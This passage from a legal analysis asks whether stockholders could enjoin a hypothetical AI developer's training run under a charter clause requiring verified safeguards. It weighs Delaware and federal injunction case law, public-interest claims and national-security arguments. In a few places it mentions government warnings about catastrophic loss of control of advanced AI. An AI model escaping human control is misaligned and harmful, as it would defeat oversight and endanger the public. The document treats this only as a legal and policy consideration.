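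Recent events do not show that one pause causes another. About two months after OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic delayed its pretraining, and OpenAI's example might have influenced that decision. But the Hugging Face attack gave both companies reason to worry, and Amodei named it as one of two reasons for his call to slow down. The companies could easily have responded to the attack independently.

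Lifland argues that pausing AI research and development first, before talks between governments, would signal to China that the United States was serious about negotiating. A foreign government would learn much less from a Delaware judge enforcing one company's charter.

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might also prevent companies from coordinating a pause. Each rival could still decide independently to slow down after an order against A, but without any promise that the others would do the same.

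It is also doubtful that an order against A would deter its rivals. A rival without a clause like A's has no reason to think that stockholders could stop its next training run in the same way. It might conclude that it should never adopt such a clause. Semafor reports that when Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause, a board member wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An order against A would show other boards how binding such a commitment can be. But if the court refused the order because of A's rivals, investors would learn that a clause like A's gives them little protection in a competitive industry, where they would most want it.

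## How does the public interest enter a dispute between private parties?

Because Delaware's test has no separate public-interest step, A has to raise harm to outsiders when the judge balances the equities. In Delaware's corporate cases, the outsiders judges have considered are mostly the company's other investors and the businesses it deals with. A will want the judge to consider a much broader group that includes its users and the whole country.

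### Other investors and business partners

In February 2024, the oil and gas producer QuarterNorth was days away from a $1.6 billion merger with Talos Energy. The majority investors had invoked a contract term that made everyone sell at once. Some minority investors supported the merger but wanted to keep their warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, and decide later when to use them. In *Mudrick Capital Management L.P. v. QuarterNorth Energy Inc*, Vice Chancellor Will (2024) refused to exempt the warrant holders from that term.

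Will thought the plaintiffs would probably lose on the contract anyway, but she called the balance of the equities the "clearest cut basis" for refusing the order. QuarterNorth had assured Talos that every warrant would convert when the merger closed. If a court had exempted some of them, Talos might have had grounds to walk away, and every investor would have lost the deal. Will believed the plaintiffs when they said they did not want to stop the merger, but their intentions made no difference because she was weighing what the order might cause.

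A's lawyers could look for a similar chain of consequences in A's own contracts. Suppose new investors have promised A $10 billion if it finishes the model by June. A two-month halt could then cost the other stockholders far more than two months of work. But A's board would have accepted that condition knowing what the charter forbade. If such a contract could defeat the clause, A could escape any charter restriction by promising someone else to break it.

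The other investors' wishes are also less clear in A's case. Holders of just over 93% of QuarterNorth's shares had voted for the merger, so Will knew what most of them wanted. Nobody has asked A's stockholders about the training run. They all own shares in a company whose charter contains the clause, and some may be relieved if a court enforces it.

Will also discussed *Boesky v. CX Partners* (1988), an older Chancery decision that should help A's stockholders. The lender in that case had a contractual right to block certain payments by a partnership in default, which gave it bargaining power. Chancellor Allen held that no award of money could reliably make up for losing that power. Will found that QuarterNorth's warrant holders had no such power to lose, because they had agreed to the forced sale. A's stockholders do have it, because while the clause holds, A must either satisfy its evaluators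 or ask the stockholders for an amendment. They lose it once the model exists, because A no longer needs to do either.

In the *El Paso* case, other investors' interests outweighed a much stronger claim. El Paso, a pipeline company, had agreed to sell itself to Kinder Morgan for 37% more than its market price. Its adviser, Goldman Sachs, owned a stake in Kinder Morgan worth about $4 billion. El Paso's chief executive, who negotiated the price, had not told his board that he hoped to later buy part of the business from Kinder Morgan. Strine, who then headed the Court of Chancery, was plainly troubled by these conflicts of interest, but he denied the motion to block the sale because shareholders might lose the only offer they had.

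In both merger cases, the judge protected people who owned shares in the same company and stood to lose an offer at a known price. In *NEC Fund*, McCormick protected a rival creditor and some energy projects, whose losses were also identifiable. A can use these decisions to show that harm to outsiders counts, but they give less support to a claim that a halt would hurt millions of people by an amount nobody has measured.

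Section 124, the Delaware statute that lets a stockholder sue over an act beyond the company's powers, also protects outsiders who have contracts with the company. If the company performs the act under a contract, the court may stop performance only if everyone who signed the contract is a party to the suit and the result would be equitable. The court may also compensate them for their losses, but not for the profits they expected to make. A probably trains its models on rented computers. If the stockholders attack the rental contract, they may have to bring the cloud company into the case and let it ask for money. That is another reason to ask only for a halt to training, since A could use the same computers for permitted work.

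### When someone appeals

In Delaware, the public interest becomes a separate factor once a party appeals. The Delaware Supreme Court set the test in *Kirpat* (1998), a dispute between a business and the state's alcohol regulator. When deciding whether to suspend a ruling or grant an injunction until the appeal is over, a judge weighs four things: the chance that the appeal will succeed, irreparable harm to the party asking, substantial harm to anyone else with an interest, and harm to the public.

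Chandler (2005), in *Examen, Inc. v. VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996*, applied this test to a private corporate dispute. VantagePoint, an investor in Examen, sought an injunction to delay a merger while it appealed a ruling about its voting rights. It claimed rights under California law, although Examen was a Delaware corporation. Chandler, then head of the Court of Chancery, thought the appeal had a very remote chance of success and refused the injunction. He found that the public interest was "of no import" because granting or refusing the injunction would not affect the public.

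Examen argued that the public interest favored its side because any use of California law would harm Delaware's strong interest in governing its own corporations. Chandler agreed that a win for VantagePoint on appeal would drastically alter that interest. But he was deciding only whether an injunction during the appeal would harm the public, and he saw no reason to think it would.

This reasoning could hurt both sides in A's case. The stockholders may want to argue that the public benefits when courts enforce charters, which resembles Examen's argument. A may want to argue that the country needs to lead in AI. Under Chandler's approach, each side would have to show how the order would affect the public during the appeal. That period may be short, since the Delaware Supreme Court decided VantagePoint's appeal about a month after his ruling.

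The public-interest question also depends on who lost in the Court of Chancery. If A loses, it will ask a judge to suspend the injunction, and the question will be whether the public is worse off if A resumes training during the appeal. A would struggle to answer that while its safeguards are unverified. If the stockholders lose and ask for a halt during their appeal, the question is whether the halt would harm the public. A is much better placed to answer that question, but it will face it only if it has already won in the Court of Chancery.

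### The separate factor in federal court

In *eBay v. MercExchange*, the US Supreme Court rejected the Federal Circuit's general rule that a patent owner who proves infringement gets a permanent injunction. The owner must also show, among other things, that the injunction would not disserve the public interest. The Court later set a stricter test for preliminary injunctions in *Winter*, where the military's need to train outweighed possible harm to whales. Under that test, the plaintiff must show that the order is in the public interest, so an order that leaves the public neither better nor worse off may not qualify.

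Justice Kennedy added a warning in *eBay* about companies that buy patents mainly to charge others for using them. When the invention is a small part of a product and the owner is using the threat of an injunction as leverage in negotiations, he wrote, money may be enough and an injunction may not serve the public. A could make a similar accusation if its plaintiffs had bought their shares shortly before suing and had offered to drop the case for a payment. The accusation would be harder to make against investors who had held their shares for years and wanted only the verification that the clause requires.

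The federal appeals court that covers Delaware said in August 2026 that a judge should weigh the equities and the public interest even when a plaintiff will probably win on the law. Two nonprofits wanted to run political advertisements before the November election, but a Delaware law required them to name their donors. They argued that the trial judge had to block the law if their free-speech claim would probably succeed. Bibas (2026), writing for the court in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Albence*, disagreed, explaining that even a plaintiff with some likelihood of success and some irreparable harm can lose on the balance of the equities. The decision does not bind the Court of Chancery, but *El Paso* shows that Delaware judges take much the same view.

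Bibas put great weight on keeping things as they are until trial. Changing the situation and then changing it back disrupts everyone twice, and a court that does so shares responsibility for the harm. A would argue that it is already training, so a halt would cause the disruption. The stockholders would reply that the court should preserve the situation that existed before A broke its charter.

The stockholders have the stronger argument because of another part of the opinion. Bibas wrote that preliminary injunctions exist mainly to keep a case alive until trial. The donor law had been in force for more than a decade, and a court could still strike it down in a year or two, but A's training run could be over before trial. Bibas also held the nonprofits' unexplained delay against them, so A's stockholders should sue as soon as they learn of the run.

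Bibas noted that the balance of the equities and the public interest merge when the government is the defendant. The state could speak for the public, and the court presumed that blocking its law would cause irreparable harm. A private company such as A gets no such presumption and would have to prove that the public will suffer. A skeptical judge will notice that every public loss A describes is also a loss to A.

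### The order in *Musk v. OpenAI*

A federal judge has considered what the public would gain from an injunction against a frontier AI developer. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it more than $44 million. He later started a competitor, xAI, and sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business. On March 4, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied a preliminary injunction in *Musk v. OpenAI, Inc.*

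Musk and his fellow plaintiffs had asked that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, stop discouraging investors from funding competitors and stop sharing board members and sensitive information. They had also asked that OpenAI halt its conversion and stop doing business with companies in which the defendants had a financial interest.

Two of these requests failed because the plaintiffs had no right to make them. The people who linked the two boards had left before the plaintiffs raised the issue. The request about business dealings failed because California law lets only certain people sue over self-dealing at a nonprofit, including its current members, directors and officers and the state's attorney general. Musk was only a former member, and the attorney general had not answered his request for permission to sue on the state's behalf.

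The request about investors failed for lack of evidence. To show irreparable harm, xAI argued that AI is an unusual market where the first mover gains a lasting advantage. Its only evidence was a remark by Microsoft's chief executive that OpenAI had enjoyed a "two-year lead". The judge held that one statement was not enough to support such a sweeping argument, especially since xAI had raised more than $11 billion.

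A would be making nearly the same argument if it told a Delaware judge that a short halt would make it, or the country, lose the lead permanently. It would need more evidence than an executive's opinion. If some of its rivals started years late and still caught up, their history might even count against it, as xAI's did.

The request to halt the conversion came closest to succeeding. Musk said he had given the money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which would make the gift a charitable trust. But he had no contract, only emails, including one in which Altman assured him, after Musk had threatened to stop funding the project, that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had once considered turning it into a for-profit company. The judge called his chance of success "a toss-up".

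She then explained what would follow if there was a trust. On the public interest, she cited OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, where its founders had declared that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its technology would benefit the public. If the conversion put those aims at risk, the public would benefit from an injunction. The balance of the equities would also favor Musk, because Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She agreed that using the public's money, in the form of tax-deductible gifts, to fund a conversion to a for-profit would do irreparable harm.

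All of this depended on whether the trust existed. Because that was a toss-up, the judge refused the injunction and offered a quick trial instead. Her refusal is open to question because a toss-up arguably meets a lower standard that she quoted. Federal courts in the western states may grant an injunction when the plaintiff raises only "serious questions" on the merits, if the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favor. But she treated the other factors as dependent on the merits, so her doubt about the trust extended to them.

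The same reasoning helps A's stockholders, who would probably prove their breach. The judge looked for the public interest in the company's founding documents rather than deciding for herself what would be best for the world. If a Delaware judge read A's charter the same way, the clause would be evidence of what the public needs from A, and enforcing it would serve the public almost by definition.

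A has two good replies. First, OpenAI was a charity whose donors received tax deductions, so taxpayers had a stake in its promises, while A has always been a business. Second, an order against OpenAI's conversion would have blocked a change in its corporate form but left it free to train models, so the judge did not have to consider what the public would lose if the research stopped. Her order shows how a charter can define the public interest, but not how a court would weigh that interest against a large claimed loss of useful technology.

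No court has decided whether OpenAI's founders created a trust. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and the trial began the following spring. On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

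Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, but it is unclear whether he has filed. He may also get a hearing on his antitrust claims. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, describe a July order that could lead to one but doubt that the claims will get far.

### Would an adverse ruling stop the technology?

Copyright owners have sued most of the large AI developers for training on their work without permission, and the developers have argued that the public would suffer if they lost. Three music publishers asked a federal court in California to bar Anthropic from training future models on their song lyrics. Anthropic argued in its brief that general-purpose AI tools could not exist if developers needed a license for all their training data.

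Judge Eumi Lee refused the injunction in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* in March 2025 on other grounds. The publishers had not shown irreparable harm, since a court could later award them the license fees they said they were losing. They had also failed to define which songs the order would cover, and the list seemed likely to keep growing. A's stockholders avoid both problems, because there are no license fees to award them and their request concerns a single training run. The ruling also gives little guidance on how much the public would lose from a narrower order.

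Judge Vince Chhabria addressed the public-interest argument in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its models on pirated copies of their books. Meta said its copying was fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, and that the public interest would suffer badly if AI developers had to pay for training data. Chhabria ruled for Meta because these authors had offered almost no evidence that its models hurt the market for their books. But he called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He reasoned that developers expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from their models, so if they needed the books as much as they said, they would find a way to pay for them.

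Later events support him. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle another suit over pirated books. It released several stronger models over the following year, so it could clearly bear the cost.

Chhabria argued that a developer that loses has to get permission, which is different from having to stop. A's clause likewise only requires verification first. If the new model is as valuable to the public as A claims, A has a strong reason to pay for a fast evaluation. The judge should therefore count only what the public would lose while waiting for the evaluation.

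Unlike authors, who will usually sell permission at some price, honest evaluators cannot sell a favorable result. If A needs a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, the halt has no clear end and the loss to the public could keep growing. A would also have to admit in court that it does not know how to make its model safe, which would not help its claim that the public needs the model soon.

### Who can speak for the public?

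A halt would affect several groups of people outside the suit, and not all of them would want the same result.

| Interest | Likely effect of a halt | Who could put it to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Users and business customers | They wait longer for a better model but keep the existing ones | A, or customers as witnesses |
| Other investors | They may lose money, but they keep the restriction in their charter | A, or the investors themselves |
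| Competition | One of five developers falls behind for a time | Customers or competition authorities |
| Safety | A adds no danger until evaluators have verified its safeguards | The stockholders, in part, or an attorney general |
| Enforceable charters | Investors learn that they can rely on a clause like A's | The stockholders or Delaware's attorney general |

A will say that it speaks for its customers. It knows them better than anyone else in the courtroom, but it also profits from them, so the judge is likely to discount what it says. Testimony from specific customers would be more persuasive. A hospital, for example, might testify that it has planned a service around the new model and that no rival offers anything suitable. General statements about the benefits of AI would be much less persuasive, because they apply equally to the models that rivals will release.

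People outside the suit can ask to join it as parties or to file a brief as a friend of the court. A trade association or safety group would probably choose a brief, which costs less and is easier to get accepted. Briefs help a judge with arguments but are a poor way to prove facts, since nobody can cross-examine them. In *Musk*, the judge gave little weight even to newspaper articles about what investors had heard. Predictions of economic ruin or human extinction in a brief should get similar treatment unless a party calls a witness to support them.

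A's argument from competition is weaker than it may first appear. Swift (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex that Gonzalez Rogers remarked after the *Musk* trial that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". A's argument would be stronger if it were the only developer with low prices, or the only one that let outside researchers study its models closely.

Rivals are unreliable witnesses about the public interest because they gain from A's absence. In the *Musk* case, Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets while he was asking the court to keep them in charitable hands. The judge did not need to rely on the offer, but she noted that it undermined his claim of irreparable harm. A will look for similar conflicts among the plaintiffs suing it, many of whom may own shares in competing AI companies. Such a stockholder could still have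 a sound claim under the charter, but the judge would have less reason to accept them as a spokesman for the public.

A's directors may argue that the law has already made them the judges of the public interest. Delaware's statute requires them to weigh the stockholders' returns, the public benefit, and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. If the board weighed these and decided to train, its lawyers will argue that a court should not weigh them again. That argument suits a charter that states only a general mission, but A's charter took this decision away from the board.

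Safety is the hardest interest for A's stockholders to claim as their own. They may point to it when the judge balances the equities, just as A may point to its customers, but they own shares in one company and were not elected to represent the public. Attorneys general have a better claim to do so, and they can bring public nuisance suits in the public's name. Section 124 also recognizes suits by Delaware's attorney general to stop a corporation from carrying on unauthorized business, which gives that official a role in enforcing charters.

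If the attorney general stayed out of the case, A could argue that the state saw no threat to the public. That would be weak evidence, because officials may be short of staff, think the stockholders are already dealing with the problem, or prefer to negotiate. California's attorney general never joined Musk's suit, but he and his Delaware counterpart spent much of 2025 negotiating with OpenAI over its restructuring. They let it go ahead in October in return for commitments that included keeping the nonprofit in control. A judge in A's case could ask Delaware's attorney general for a view before deciding, and might get proposed conditions on the training run instead of a yes or no.

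## When does the national interest defeat an injunction?

A's most ambitious public-interest argument is that stopping its training run would weaken the United States. Judges have heard many such claims, but usually from the government about its own operations rather than from a company defending itself. Almost all the cases are federal, and none binds the Court of Chancery.

### Sonar and whales

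The leading case is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Navy. The Navy had planned fourteen large exercises off southern California to train crews to find quiet submarines with sonar that sends out loud pulses and detects the echoes. Environmental groups sued because the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. They said the sound could deafen whales or drive them onto beaches. The Navy answered that it had trained in those waters for forty years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. Its own assessment, however, predicted hundreds of injuries and about 170,000 disturbances of the animals' behavior.

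The trial judge let the exercises go ahead under six restrictions. The Navy accepted four, including a ban on sonar within 12 nautical miles of the coast, and challenged the other two. The first required ships to switch off the sonar whenever someone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards. The Navy already did this at 200 yards, so the order made the shutdown area 121 times larger. The second required ships to cut the sonar's power by 6 decibels, to about a quarter, during "surface ducting", when sound travels unusually far.

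Senior officers, including the head of the Navy, explained in sworn declarations what these two restrictions would do. A training scenario can take days to develop, and one shutdown could waste that work. Surface ducting is rare and unpredictable, and enemy submarines can use it to hide. The officers said crews had to train at full power when it occurred because they might not get another chance, whereas the lower courts had thought that a restriction on rare conditions would do little harm.

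Chief Justice Roberts deferred heavily to the Navy officers' professional judgment and lifted both sonar restrictions. The plaintiffs' worst likely loss was harm to an unknown number of the animals they studied and watched, while a badly trained crew could lose a ship. *Winter v. NRDC* (2009), a case note in a Tulane law journal, reports that the Navy would have won even if the plaintiffs had shown a "near certainty" of irreparable harm. But Roberts added that "military interests do not always trump other considerations". Justice Breyer would have kept milder versions of the restrictions that let a ship keep using its sonar at a critical point in an exercise.

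Lightbody warned in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that the decision might encourage judges to defer more whenever the executive invokes national security. She also noted that the Navy would finish its exercises before any trial, so the preliminary ruling effectively settled the dispute.

### BlackBerry users in government

The BlackBerry case is closer to A's because the defendant was a private company. NTP, a small firm that owned patents on wireless email, had won a jury verdict against Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry. NTP wanted a federal judge in Virginia to shut down the BlackBerry service in the United States.

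In November 2005, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which tells a court about the federal government's stake in a case without making the government a party. United Press International's *Networking* (2005) quotes the department's argument that the injunction "would, literally, prevent RIM from providing the services" that governments needed to keep using their BlackBerrys.

The department mainly wanted an exception for government users. A patent owner can sue the United States for compensation but cannot stop the government's own use of an invention, and NTP had agreed to exempt government and emergency workers. But according to Deeth Williams Wall's *BlackBerry® — An Essential Government Service*, the department saw no simple way for RIM to tell which of its users worked for the federal government. The legal news service Out-Law reported that the department asked for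 90 days to compile a list.

At a hearing in February 2006, the department's lawyers spoke for about one million users, including contractors and private first responders, according to an account published by the Federalist Society. A week later, RIM paid NTP $612.5 million to settle, so the judge never decided whether the government's needs should limit the injunction.

An exception for government customers would be harder to draft in A's case, because a single training run produces the model that every customer will use. Exempting that run for the government would nullify the order. On the other hand, agencies would keep A's existing models, whereas BlackBerry users risked losing a service they already had.

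### The Pentagon Papers

In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the newspaper had begun to print parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The government sought an injunction against further publication on national security grounds and lost. In that case, as in the later hydrogen-bomb case, the government used security as a reason to grant an injunction, whereas A would use it as a reason to refuse one.

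The trial judge, Murray Gurfein, held a closed hearing where officials could identify the documents that would do serious damage. He found they had given no convincing reason to fear much worse than embarrassment. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the government had not met the heavy burden the First Amendment places on anyone seeking to stop publication.

In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Stewart accepted that the government was right about some of the documents, but could not say that publishing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice White believed that publication would do substantial harm but still voted against the injunction, partly because Congress had not authorized one. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

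A Delaware judge would not demand that much certainty from A, because the First Amendment raised the government's burden in 1971. But Gurfein's method would work well for claims about AI. The judge could close the courtroom and ask which government program a halt would harm, and when.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, two federal courts weighed national security against harm to a frontier AI developer and reached opposite conclusions. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, had asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

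On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before trial, counting the chilling of open discussion about AI safety among the harms to the public (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She called national security "a weighty interest" but found no evidence that the measures would prevent "any specific articulable risk" to it.

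The government changed its explanation during the case. An official first swore that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. After it emerged that the company had no access to the model once the military installed it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future update.

The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation became final, the official who wrote the risk assessment told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The government had also obeyed Lin's first injunction for five months and could not point to any resulting harm. Her ruling did not force the military to use Claude, because it left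 the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic.

Anthropic did worse in Washington. On April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. They accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its financial losses if it later won. But they called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", whereas suspending the designation would have made the military prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier during an active conflict. The judges decided on that balance alone, without saying who was likely to win.

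In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority gave the department "more deference" because the question involved national security, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without bad intent. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception.

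The majority also disagreed with Lin about the department's motive. It attributed the designation to the contract dispute rather than to Anthropic's speech, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates.

The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

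The different statutes explain part of the disagreement, but the judges also approached the balance differently. Lin asked what danger the government's measures prevented, while the D.C. Circuit asked in April what a court order would make the military do. An order against A would not make the military do anything, so the D.C. Circuit's main worry barely applies to A's case.

A can still quote the D.C. Circuit's description of Claude as "vital AI technology". The stockholders can reply that the same judges did not treat a developer's lost revenue as a loss to the country. They can also quote Hegseth, who told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from".

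### What the government's successes had in common

| Case | Who asserted the security interest | Evidence | Could an exception protect it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Winter* | The Navy, about its own training | Officers' sworn accounts of what each restriction would do | Only partly, in the majority's view | Navy won |
| BlackBerry | The Justice Department, about government users | The number of users and the difficulty of identifying them | Yes, once the government had listed them | Settled without a ruling |
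| Pentagon Papers | The executive | Mostly general warnings | Possibly, for particular documents | Government lost |
| Anthropic in California | The Department of War | A four-page memorandum and changing explanations | Yes, the department could end its contracts | Government lost |
| Anthropic in Washington, April | The Department of War | Its need for unrestricted models and its poor relations with the supplier | No, a suspension would prolong those relations | Government won |

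A government agency asserted the national interest in all five cases, so official backing cannot be enough by itself. The agency did best when it described a specific burden that the court's order would place on its own work, and worst when the judge could not connect the asserted danger to the order or when the government could protect itself by narrower means.

Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* offers a useful principle in its title. An admiral knows more than a judge about how a sonar crew trains, so it makes sense for the judge to defer on that point. No official has comparable experience of what happens to a country when one of several AI developers stops training for two months, and A's executives have no claim to deference.

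### The case for letting A continue

Suppose A's foreign rival is Chinese. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House wrote that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, and President Trump called technological dominance a "national security imperative". In December 2025, he signed an order setting out a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge conflicting state AI laws. A would argue that a Delaware order halting an American developer while a Chinese one keeps working is the kind of burden that federal policy opposes.

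A can also show that the government relies on frontier models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. A's best witness would be an official who could swear that a named program needs A's next model by a certain date and that no other supplier's model would do. The stockholders would then struggle to distinguish *Winter*.

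Without such a witness, the country's loss is probably much smaller than A's. Suppose A would reach some capability in month six, another American developer in month seven and the Chinese developer in month nine, giving the United States a three-month lead. If the judge stops A, the second American company still gets there in month seven, cutting the lead to two months. The country loses only the one-month gap between A and the next American developer, however long the halt lasts.

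The loss would be larger if A's model had abilities that other American models lacked, or if agencies had built systems that worked only with A's models. It would also be larger if A were the only American company near the frontier, though that would weaken A's futility defense.

The policy documents give A less support than their language suggests. The December order targets state AI laws, whereas A's stockholders are enforcing a promise in the company's charter under ordinary corporate law. The White House acknowledged in the Action Plan that developers poorly understand how frontier models work inside, and that this makes the models harder to use in defense. It called for research on controlling AI systems and for evaluations of their national security risks. A clause that makes A wait for evaluators to verify its safeguards serves some of the same aims.

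### The case for stopping A

The stockholders can argue that an injunction would also serve the national interest, because an accident with a very capable model would harm the country. They can cite Amodei, Altman and Musk, who all favored a slowdown in September. Their companies would lose money from slower development, so their support is evidence that a modest delay would not ruin the country.

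It is weaker evidence for stopping A alone, because Amodei wants developers to slow down together and to stay ahead of authoritarian states. A's directors could agree with him and still oppose the injunction.

Governments have also warned about losing control of AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," including harm from unintended problems of control. A can answer that the United States signed under President Biden and that his successor has put more weight on speed.

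In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program before deploying them. The tests would cover loss of control. The bill shows that senators of both parties consider the danger serious enough to justify keeping a model off the market.

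But a bill is not law, and A could use this evidence in its own defense by arguing that a judge should not stop a dangerous model while Congress is still deciding whether the government should have that power. Justice White relied on a similar point in the Pentagon Papers case. The argument would be strong if the stockholders wanted the judge to invent a restriction on training, but A's charter already contains one. Even if Congress leaves the industry unregulated, a company can still be bound by a stricter promise to its own investors.

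A judge might reasonably conclude that the national interest does not clearly favor either side. Official policy favors speed, but some of the same officials accept that the technology is dangerous and that nobody fully understands it. In that situation, general statements about the country's future should not outweigh a clear breach of the charter.

### If the federal government files a statement

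A statute lets the attorney general send lawyers to look after the country's interests in state or federal court, and the Justice Department regularly uses it to file statements of interest in private disputes. In February 2026, the department joined the federal patent office in a filing in *Collision Communications v. Samsung*, a patent case in which a Texas judge was considering a permanent injunction (USPTO, 2026).

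IPWatchdog's *DOJ and USPTO File Statement Backing Injunctions for NPEs* (2026) reports that the statement was the agencies' third of its kind, and that they acknowledged courts must still consider the public interest. Rich, in *USPTO and DOJ Statement of Interest in Collision Communications*, likens a statement of interest to "the ultimate amicus brief" and complains that this one favored patent owners even though it formally supported neither side.

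A Delaware judge should weigh a government statement about A by its content. In the BlackBerry case, the government described its own users and had information that nobody else in the courtroom had. In *Collision*, it gave an opinion on how injunctions encourage innovation, which a judge can consider like any other informed argument. If the government repeated the Action Plan, its filing would resemble the *Collision* statement. The filing would deserve far more weight if the government named the programs at risk and provided sworn declarations that the stockholders' lawyers could test in a closed hearing.

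Even a forceful statement from the executive branch would not bind the judge. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to an international court's ruling about 51 Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the memorandum was not binding federal law because neither Congress nor a treaty had given the President the power to make it so.

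A could cite *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it conflicted with the President's foreign policy. But the President had expressed that policy in formal agreements with other governments, and California's law addressed the same subject. A stockholders' suit over a corporate charter is much further from foreign affairs than that law was.

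The government can also do more than make a statement. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can require companies to put defense orders ahead of other work. If he lawfully ordered A to deliver the new model, federal law would override the charter, and a Delaware judge would probably have to let A comply. A judge could therefore ask the Justice Department why the government has not ordered the model if it is essential. There may be a good reason, such as the time a formal order takes, but asking would help the judge tell a real need from a favor to an influential company.

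The judge should also compare the statement with the government's conduct. In February 2026, the administration tried to remove one frontier developer's products from every federal agency. It would have to explain why the country could do without Claude but could not wait two months for A's next model. (The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic remained free to train models and sell them to other customers.)

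If the government stays silent, that counts somewhat against A. The Justice Department spoke up in the BlackBerry case when an injunction threatened its employees' email, so it would presumably do the same if a halt threatened a weapons program. A can also ask its government customers for declarations. If none will sign one, the judge has reason to doubt that the need is urgent. Shell's warning about fuel for the armed forces lacked this kind of support.

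But a court may have to rule on a preliminary injunction before a federal department can respond, and agencies may not want to reveal what they use the models for. The judge could invite the Justice Department to comment by a fixed date and offer to hear sensitive evidence in private. If the department didn't reply in time, the judge would have to decide on the evidence A had produced.

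## Does a risk spread over the whole world count as harm?

If A tells the judge that a halt would hurt the whole country, its stockholders will want to answer that an unsafe model could hurt the whole world. But civil courts mostly deal with harm to particular people. The miller in Baltimore, for example, could sue because his own water was fouled. A small chance of a disaster that would kill everyone is a diffuse risk, meaning that so many people share it that no plaintiff bears it differently from everyone else.

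Stockholders might claim part of that risk as a loss to their own investments, or rely on a charter that protects outsiders. An attorney general can claim it on the public's behalf. Each must then persuade a judge to act on a danger that probably won't happen.

### Investors who own a piece of everything

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder who campaigns on corporate governance, tried the investment argument in 2022, when he sued Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Institutions owned about 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of them also owned shares in many other companies. Such diversified investors do well when the whole economy does well, so if Meta increases its profits by harming everyone else, they may lose more on their other shares than they gain on Meta. McRitchie argued that the directors' duty to "stockholders" therefore included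 a duty to avoid such harm. *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024) reports that The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that promotes this view of investing, supported his suit.

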